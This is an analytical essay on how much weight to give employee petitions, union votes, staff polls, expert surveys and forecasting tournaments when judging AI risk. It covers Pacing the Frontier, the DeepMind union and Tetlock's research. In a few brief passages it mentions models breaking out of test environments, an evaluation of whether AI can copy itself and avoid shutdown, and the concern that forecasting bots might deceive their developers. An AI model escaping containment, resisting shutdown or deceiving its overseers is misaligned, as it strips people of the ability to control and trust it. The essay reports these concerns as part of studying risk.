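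No one yet knows whose judgement was best, because it is too early to tell whether the expected progress will appear. Even a clear outcome would be weak evidence about which kind of judge to trust with the next decision. Suppose one judge is right 60% of the time and another 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On a single question, both are right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. They therefore do equally well 58% of the time, and in another 6% of cases the weaker judge is right and the stronger one wrong. In Anthropic's case, the judges also answered different questions. The staff assessed a model's fitness for a job in February, METR measured the pace of progress up to October, and the company's leaders made a forecast in November.

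## What do employee petitions and staff votes tell us?

Anthropic's polls included at most 18 employees, whom the company chose. Far more AI workers have signed petitions, and some have voted in a union ballot. Readers can easily mistake the number of people who took part in these actions for the result of a staff vote.

### Why a petition is not a vote

A vote has a fixed list of eligible voters and counts both supporters and opponents, while a petition counts only supporters. An employee who doesn't sign may disagree, but may also be undecided, busy, afraid of the employer or unaware of the petition. Suppose 40 of 1,000 employees sign. It could be that 800 agree and one in 20 of them signed, or that 200 agree and one in five of them signed. A vote would pass easily in the first case and fail badly in the second.

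Signers also select themselves, and people with strong feelings are more likely to sign. A random sample avoids this problem and needs far fewer people. If 400 randomly chosen employees all answer a question, the result will usually be within five percentage points of what the whole staff would say. If only 300 of them answer and 180 say yes, support among the 400 is between 45% (if everyone else would have said no) and 70% (if everyone else would have said yes). A petition gives no upper limit, because anyone who hasn't signed might agree.

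Organisers usually word a petition to attract signatures, so a long list of names may show only that the wording was mild. Later signers can also see who has already signed, and some will join because they trust a colleague's judgement or want to please a boss. This makes signatures correlated, just as votes are when staff copy a leader.

A petition can show people where their colleagues stand, which a secret ballot can't. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) describes a February letter in which employees urged Google and OpenAI to refuse Pentagon demands that Anthropic had rejected. The signers argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The organisers verified signatures but let signers stay anonymous.

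### Pacing the Frontier

The largest petition of this kind is *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of several frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities growing beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argued that the world may therefore need a way to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

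The signers did not ask any company to pause or slow down now. They also did not say what the tools should be, what evidence should trigger their use or who should decide. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, as saying "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

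The launch-day list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Nolan reported more than 1,200 signers the next day, and the total reached 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) described it in *Open letters about AI development*. Almost half of the first signers worked at Anthropic:

| Company | Signers in the launch-day list | Share of all signers | Rough share of the company's staff |
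|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |

The last column uses Andrew Trask's figures, which appear in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Trask used slightly later signature counts and took staff numbers from LinkedIn. The Google figure is especially rough because Trask compared all Google signers with about 10,200 people at Google DeepMind, though at least one signer worked at Google Cloud.

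Overall, about 4% of staff at the three companies had signed by that evening, but the other 96% didn't necessarily disagree. The fivefold difference between Anthropic's and Google's signing rates may not reflect an equal difference in agreement, since Anthropic's staff may have been more likely to hear about the text or to feel safe signing it.

The statement's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer also signed, as did Meta's chief AI scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Senior people were far more likely to sign than the average employee, which Mowshowitz attributes to the organisers focusing on them. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier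 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the petition. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the language. Signing at these two companies meant agreeing with management, so the petition is poor evidence of whether staff would oppose their leaders on safety. It may still accurately record what the signers believe.

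The 62 signatures from Meta may be stronger evidence of conviction, because the employees who signed were publicly taking a position close to the one their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was attacking. On the day of the launch, he complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### What the signers believed

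Seventy of the launch-day signers added comments, which akrolsmir also saved. They disagree about how dangerous the situation is and about what to do:

- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
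- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.
- David Clyde, also of OpenAI, was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon.
- Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.
- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building AI smarter than humans, without knowing how to control it, "insane and suicidal".

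Hadfield and Clyde would presumably vote differently on a pause next month, but both are counted in the same total. The commenters are also a small, self-selected part of a self-selected group, so nobody can use their comments to estimate the result of such a vote.

Some comments contain first-hand evidence. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, wrote that AI was doing more of his team's work every month, including experiment design, and had significantly increased the team's rate of progress. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, reported going from writing code with some help from Claude to writing none. A company's report might leave out such observations. They are evidence about whether AI is automating research, but not about whether the United States and China could verify a joint slowdown, a subject on which most engineers have no special knowledge.

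### Soares and Mowshowitz on the wording

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, reviewed the statement clause by clause. He was glad it existed and praised its frankness about automated research, but thought it was "softpedaling" the danger. Its first sentence says that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge's safety, someone would close it immediately.

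His other main complaint was that the phrase "emerging risks" was ambiguous. It could refer to models breaking out of test environments, as had just happened, or to future machines replacing humanity. He suspected the public would read it the first way while many signers meant the second. He also thought mentioning "security measures" and "oversight" made the problem sound manageable by ordinary methods. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

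Mowshowitz agreed about the first sentence and preferred Soares's version of the request. But he supported the published text, because many people wouldn't have signed if it had said "stop". He thought security and oversight were necessary, even if not sufficient, and he defended the ambiguity about risks as deliberate and correct. In his view, the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing important names. They had separated preparing to slow down from doing it, chosen "pace" over "pause", and left out the full extent of the danger, so that people with quite different beliefs could sign.

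That is a good defence of the statement as a way to influence Washington. A congressman backed it within a week, as Gottheimer (2026) announced in *STATEMENT*. But on measurement, the defence supports Soares's complaint. If the organisers chose words that people could sign for different reasons, the number of signatures shows how many people accepted the words, not how many held any particular belief about the risk. Organisers could partly solve this by adding a few questions to the signing page, such as whether each signer would support a six-month pause now.

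The Next Web reported that some critics asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down, while others suspected large companies of trying to keep out smaller rivals. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." His objection applies much more to Amodei than to a recruiter or junior engineer, who cannot stop anything alone. Executives can point to the competitive pressure described in the statement, but they could still have said what their own companies would do if rivals agreed to do the same.

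### The DeepMind union vote

In spring 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal. Soon afterwards, staff at Google DeepMind in London asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite.

Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition, according to the union. Headlines reported that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise, but only CWU members could vote. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that there had been no vote among DeepMind employees in general. People who have joined a union would be expected to support recognition. The CWU's statement, *Google AI Workers to Enter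 Union Recognition Talks* (2026), gives the percentage but not the number of voters.

Without that number, the 98% result doesn't show what share of the London office voted yes. The office has about 1,200 staff. If 50 members voted, 49 of them said yes, or 4% of the office. If 600 voted, 588 said yes, or 49%.

The union's members asked for four things:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
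- the return of Google's promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, which it had dropped in February 2025
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for individual employees to refuse work on moral grounds.

DeepMind staff also considered "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to significantly improve core products, as Computer Weekly described in *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

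Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionize" and that it valued dialogue with employees. On 19 May it declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. The whole London office was due to vote by December. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account based on talks with union supporters, the union will represent all 1,200 employees if more vote for it than against. That ballot will be much better evidence of what DeepMind's London staff want, because opponents can vote too.

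Even a clear win might not give the staff a say over military contracts, the issue that led them to organise. According to Steinhorn's sources, management argues that the union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours.

The demands are mostly about values. The union's main objection would remain even if Gemini worked perfectly, so the 98% is no evidence that Google misjudged a technical risk, though researchers may know better than their managers how reliably the model identifies a target. The demand for a right to refuse differs from the demand to end military use because it would let each employee decide only about their own work.

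People can hold both kinds of concern. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and resigned from DeepMind in October. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she left over current military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse. Someone who saw only her July signature could have misjudged which danger troubled her most.

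### Project Maven and staff leverage

The promise that DeepMind's staff want back came from an earlier protest. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

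The signers were about 5% of a workforce of some 85,000, a share similar to that of *Pacing the Frontier*. They got much of what they wanted without a majority because Google had reason to fear bad publicity and the loss of engineers it could not easily replace. The contract was also small for a company of Google's size, so giving it up cost little.

Project Maven continued with other contractors despite their success. Computer Weekly cites reports that the US military has used Maven for targeting in the Iran war. Google also withdrew its promise seven years later. Staff pressure changed what one company did for a time, but its competitors could still do the work. A staff vote to pause would face the same problem.

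The 2026 protests against the Pentagon deal have so far achieved much less. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts trying to stop the deal by lobbying the senior Google scientist Jeff Dean and eventually messaging the chief executive, but Google signed it anyway. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their position since 2018. One DeepMind researcher said that staff had never had direct power, only the ability to make controversial projects too costly to continue.

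Steinhorn's sources are more optimistic. They say that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and that the company has avoided layoffs for years because it worries about losing them. Both accounts may be right. A few hundred AI researchers could seriously harm a company by leaving or refusing to work, but their letter puts little pressure on management if it expects them to stay. The 2018 letter came with resignations, and almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign when they demanded Altman's return in November 2023.

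### The right to warn

Staff can also have influence through what they know. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that AI companies hold important information about risks, have weak obligations to share it with governments and cannot be relied on to share it voluntarily. Employees are among the few people who could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements often prevent them.

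The signers asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

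The letter's signatories had in mind OpenAI's recent practice of asking departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped this practice in May 2024 after the press reported it, so the letter did not cause the change. A 2025 California law protects some AI workers from retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but it is unclear how much the letter contributed to that law.

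We can't estimate what staff in general think from a list of 13 people, but the signers were not relying on numbers. On a factual question, such as whether a company hid a failed safety test, a document from one well-placed employee may be better evidence than a thousand signatures from people who have all read the same report.

The same problem has since come up at DeepMind. After resigning, Liguori published an employment contract that barred researchers from ever criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend such clauses retroactively. If so, one former employee may have won a concession faster than 600 signers did. Such clauses also affect how to interpret petitions, since people who have promised not to criticise their employer may not sign even if they fully agree.

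### The Chicago poll of July 1945

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, took part in a staff poll about the use of the atomic bomb. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory's work, asked its director, Farrington Daniels, to find out what the scientists thought. On 12 July 1945, four days before the first nuclear test, Daniels asked 150 of them to choose one of five options. He and Compton published the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948:

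| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would be militarily most effective in bringing a quick surrender with few American losses | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
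| Don't use the bomb militarily, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

This poll was a much better tool than a petition because it offered a range of answers, including ones the government would like, and recorded support for each. But the result depends on how one groups the options. The middle three total 83%, so a large majority wanted some kind of demonstration first. The first three total 87%, so an even larger majority accepted full military use, at least if Japan refused to surrender. Compton later stressed the 87% figure.

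The most popular option was also ambiguous, as "emerging risks" was in 2026. A "military demonstration in Japan" might mean exploding a bomb over an empty area, or destroying a military base and everyone in it. Some of the 69 may even have had in mind something close to what happened at Hiroshima, but with a smaller target.

The poll had no visible effect. Compton sent the results to the army on 24 July, and the order to use the bomb went out the next day. He also passed on a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, in which 70 scientists at the laboratory asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held the petition back until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Truman apparently never saw it.

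The scientists knew more than almost anyone about how destructive the bomb would be, but little about Japan's secret diplomacy or the plans for an invasion, which mattered just as much for predicting whether a demonstration would bring surrender. So their expertise covered only part of the factual question, and the choice also involved a judgement about killing civilians to shorten a war.

The Chicago scientists also had almost no bargaining power. Their laboratory had largely finished its part of the work by July 1945, and the bombs were at other sites. If they had refused to continue in 1943, the government would have had to listen. AI employees have more bargaining power for now, because companies still need them to build the next model.

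### Conditional pledges

Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. That is true of individual researchers as well as companies. A researcher who resigns or refuses to work while others carry on may lose their career without slowing anything down. One proposed way around this is a conditional pledge, in which researchers promise to take some step, such as refusing to work on automated AI research, only if enough others promise the same. Economists call this an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

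Suppose a researcher would lose 10 units of value by refusing to work and gain 15 from taking part in a successful joint refusal. She thinks the effort will fail without her, and that there is a 40% chance enough colleagues will join. An ordinary pledge commits her to refuse whether or not they join, so its expected value is 0.4 × 15 − 10 = −4 and she doesn't sign. She would sign a conditional pledge, which commits her only if enough colleagues join, because its expected value is 0.4 × (15 − 10) = 2.

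The pledge can also reveal support that an open protest would miss. Suppose 100 researchers would refuse whatever others did, and another 300 would refuse only if at least 400 people did so. A walkout would stall at 100, but a pledge that takes effect at 400 signatures could recruit all 400. The organisers cannot know the right threshold in advance, and if they set it at 500, nobody would be bound. They could instead let each signer name a minimum number of participants, and bind the largest group in which everyone's minimum is met.

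A trusted third party could verify identities and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. This would protect signers from their employers and stop early signers from influencing later ones. A signature on the pledge would also be more informative than one on a petition, because the signer accepts a real chance of suffering personally for it.

A conditional pledge removes the fear of acting alone, but people can still be tempted to let others act for them. If the pledge would succeed without the researcher in the example, she could decline to sign and gain the 15 units without losing the 10. Conditional pledges are also hard to enforce. The Free State Project asked people to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. It reached that number in 2016, and five years later most of the signers had not moved. A pledge to quit a highly paid job would probably have the same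 problem unless signers put up money they would lose by backing out.

The threshold should also apply to each company separately. Almost half of the first signers of *Pacing the Frontier* worked at Anthropic. If only the total number of signers mattered, a pledge could take effect with most of them at one company. That could slow the company whose staff worried most while its rivals carried on. Requiring, for example, 30% of the research staff at each leading company to sign would avoid this, but the company with the least worried staff could then prevent the pledge from taking effect.

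Such pledges would also lose force as companies automate more of their research. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted to unionise before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable. Clymer and colleagues proposed counting a company's research as mostly automated once switching off its AI agents would do more damage than a strike by half of its engineers and researchers. Staff would therefore have lost much of their leverage over automated AI research by the time it was well under way.

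## Do experts judge AI risk better than other people?

A company that doesn't want to put a safety question to its staff can put it to experts instead. At least four groups could claim to be the right ones:

- AI researchers, who build the systems
- safety researchers, who study how the systems go wrong
- forecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects
- risk engineers, who estimate how often complex technology, such as a nuclear power plant, will fail.

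AI researchers know the most about how the systems work, but that doesn't make them good at predicting how they will affect the world. A researcher who changes a training method often learns within days whether the model improved, and gets better with practice. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on predictions of catastrophe. The effects of a new model also depend on criminals, rival companies, governments and ordinary users, and an engineer may know no more about these groups than anyone else does.

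Safety researchers have thought harder about the dangers of AI than other people have. But many chose the field because they already believed AI was dangerous, so their agreement that it is dangerous is weaker evidence than it looks.

Risk engineers work out the chance of a disaster from the chances of smaller failures. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past three safeguards, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flaw disables all three, the risk is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher. Risk engineers are trained to look for such shared flaws, but they usually take their failure rates from years of operating records. For AI, they would have to guess the most important numbers, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might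 try to escape human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert prediction. He became interested in the subject in the 1980s because respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over almost two decades, Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They typically gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

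*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) found that the average expert predicted little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. Experts were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. Outcomes they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially on long-term questions about their own subject.

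These results show that credentials are a poor guide to accuracy, but some people can still forecast well. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a four-year forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date, and randomly assigned some to training and some to teams. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and people in teams were about 23% more accurate than people working alone. The project combined the volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to the better forecasters, and these combined forecasts beat the tournament's official comparison group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

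The project called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year "superforecasters". About 70% of them kept that status the following year, compared with the 2% or so who would have kept it by luck alone.

Forecasters usually compete on Brier scores, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Most of the project's questions were settled within about a year, which let it score people often enough to find the best ones. In Tetlock's earlier research, accuracy fell towards chance on forecasts made about five years ahead. AI companies therefore have good reason to ask superforecasters whether a rival will release a comparable model by June, but the superforecasters' record is much less relevant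 to whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether superforecasters and specialists would agree about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and later in mixed teams. Participants could win prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

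The two groups' median forecasts about AI were far apart:

| Event by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction, leaving fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |

A government that would tolerate at most a 1% chance of extinction would have to act if it accepted the specialists' forecast, but not if it accepted the superforecasters'. So whoever decides which group counts as the experts may also decide the policy.

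Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. In a later exercise, people from the two extremes worked together to find out why they disagreed. The worried side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about 1 point. Most of the disagreement was about things that nobody will be able to check by 2030.

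Both groups may have been unrepresentative. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted concern about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned their title by answering short-term questions, where the safest answer is often that little will change.

By 2025, the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI and that the superforecasters did so by more:

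| Result | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results are not independent, because one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, explains most of them. If they amount to a single piece of evidence of typical strength, they favour the specialists over the superforecasters by only about 3 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities together, giving 0.0020 for the specialists and 0.000031 for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Either way, the specialists predicted the pace of AI progress better.

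Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked near the bottom 3% of participants. But individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to match the trend rule.

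The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on extinction risk to trust, but they found no relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Only a few of the questions were about AI, so a relationship specific to AI could still exist.

Waiting won't do much to show which group is right either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of reaching 2100 without an AI-caused extinction, and the specialists gave it 97%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.03, so survival until then would be almost no evidence about which group was right. Experts can have a record on related questions, such as the speed of AI progress, but never on extinction itself.

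### What surveys of experts show

A few dozen specialists in a tournament may not represent their field, so researchers have also surveyed much larger groups. In autumn 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals answered questions about the future of AI. The organisers randomly varied the wording of some questions, which made a large difference to their answers.

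The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. When the question specified that humans' inability to control advanced AI would be the cause, the median was 10%. The more specific outcome cannot be more likely, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming the cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

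Researchers' forecasts of automation were even more inconsistent. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, and an even chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to explain. The forecasts were also unstable. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for tasks was 2060.

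The public is even more sensitive to wording. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the typical answer was a few percent. When it asked for odds as "1 in X" and gave examples of other unlikely events, the typical answer fell below one in a million. Anyone who polls experts or employees about small risks should therefore ask in more than one way and publish all the answers.

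Since 2025 the institute has run a panel that can show whether experts change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The 339 experts generally expected faster progress than the public did, and they usually expected more progress than superforecasters where the two groups disagreed.

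Even these experts may have underestimated AI progress. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about a 6% chance each year. About a year after the forecast, in September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This does not prove the forecast was bad, since events with a 6% chance sometimes happen, but the tournament's participants made the same kind of error in 2022.

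People who run a survey can also easily misread the answers, as happened with this panel. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each description fitted best. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability that each scenario would happen. But someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for "rapid" while believing it had no chance. Readers pointed out the mistake and the institute revised its report, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*.

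By mid-2026 the panel had reached its eighth wave. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, members again answered the first wave's question about AI's effect on society by 2040 and also forecast near-term results on METR's test of the length of tasks AI can complete. The near-term forecasts will be more useful to a company choosing advisers, because the company can soon find out who was right.

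Forecasts about automated AI research would be even more useful, but few exist. METR (2025) and the institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much AI would speed up research, given various hypothetical test results. This format is useful because a company could look up the forecast that matches its actual results. However, eighteen people are too few to show which group makes better forecasts.

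### When a few good judges beat a crowd

A company with records of past forecasts can average the answers of a small group of its most accurate forecasters. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, tested this on 90 sets of judgements from laboratory experiments and professional economic forecasts. They ranked people by past accuracy and averaged the answers of the top five. These small groups did well in a much wider range of conditions than the whole crowd or the single person with the best record.

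The results depended on how much people differed in ability and how often their estimates fell on both sides of the truth, which Mannes and colleagues call bracketing. If the true value is 100, estimates of 90 and 120 average 105, an error of 5, although the two people are wrong by 10 and 20. Estimates of 110 and 120 average 115, an error of 15, which is the same as the two people's average error. The whole crowd does best when people are about equally able and often bracket the truth, while the best individual does best when abilities differ greatly and everyone tends to err in the same direction. Five good judges are a sensible choice when a company doesn't know which situation it faces.

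An invented example shows why. Suppose a company has 50 people who estimate how many months it will take a rival to catch up. Five of them have a typical error of 10 months and the other 45 have a typical error of 30. None is biased on average. The table gives the typical error of each group's average:

| Whose estimates the company uses | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
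| One of the five good judges | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| All five good judges | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| All 50 people | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Five weaker judges, chosen by mistake | 13.4 | 18.0 |

When people's errors are independent, the full crowd narrowly does best, because its many mistakes cancel out. A modest correlation between errors makes the crowd less accurate than one good judge, while the five good judges lose only a little accuracy. But if the company picks five weaker judges by mistake, it would have done better to ask everyone.

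*The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) tested whether organisers can identify in advance who will judge well. It used data from fantasy football, in which millions of people pick real players from the English Premier League and score points for how well those players do. Although luck plays a large part in the game, small groups selected on past results beat the crowd as a whole in later matches. Many participants would also have done better by copying one person with a good record than by making their own choices.

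The same thing happens with AI forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. The ten best bots lost by an average of 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from a tie. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had beaten the leading bots by 20 points. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, once wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best humans. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) concedes that they are now close.

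AI companies could therefore add bots to a forecasting panel cheaply. But it would be unwise to rely on the bots to judge whether models from the same family are deceiving their developers, because the bots might be deceptive too.

Football and Metaculus both provide plenty of scored answers. A company deciding on a pause should select judges by their record on AI progress, cyberattacks or competitors' releases, but it has to assume that the same people are also better at judging whether a new kind of safeguard will hold. The company also lacks data for the optimal weights described earlier, and a simple average of five people's judgments is less sensitive than those weights to errors in estimating how good each person is.

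### How reliably do experts judge safety proposals?

Before a company can reduce a risk, someone has to decide which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, published by Anthropic's alignment researchers in August, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this kind of judgement by asking AI models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experts had compared. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that a human expert would agree on 77%.

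The 77% is how often two experts agree, and they could be right more or less often than that. Suppose each expert independently identifies the better proposal with probability q. The probability that both are right or both are wrong is q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.77 when q is about 0.87. If the experts do judge independently, then, they are good judges, and a majority of three would be right about 95% of the time. But experts who trained together and follow the same fashions could agree 77% of the time while being right much less often. Telling these cases apart would require knowing whether the research later succeeded.

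Even on the favourable reading, if a company asks one expert to choose between two safety plans, a second expert would choose the other plan nearly one time in four. That is a good reason to ask several experts, and to be suspicious when a company cites only one in support of a close decision.

The AI models did much worse. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, two of which scored near chance and one below it. These models write much of the code at leading AI companies, so they are an unusually clear example of being good at building AI but not very good at judging safety plans. Comparing two research proposals is easier in one respect than judging whether a system is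 safe to release, because the expert can read each proposal in full.

### Experts inside the companies

Outside experts can judge a company's safety claims only if they see the evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". It said evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and that their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

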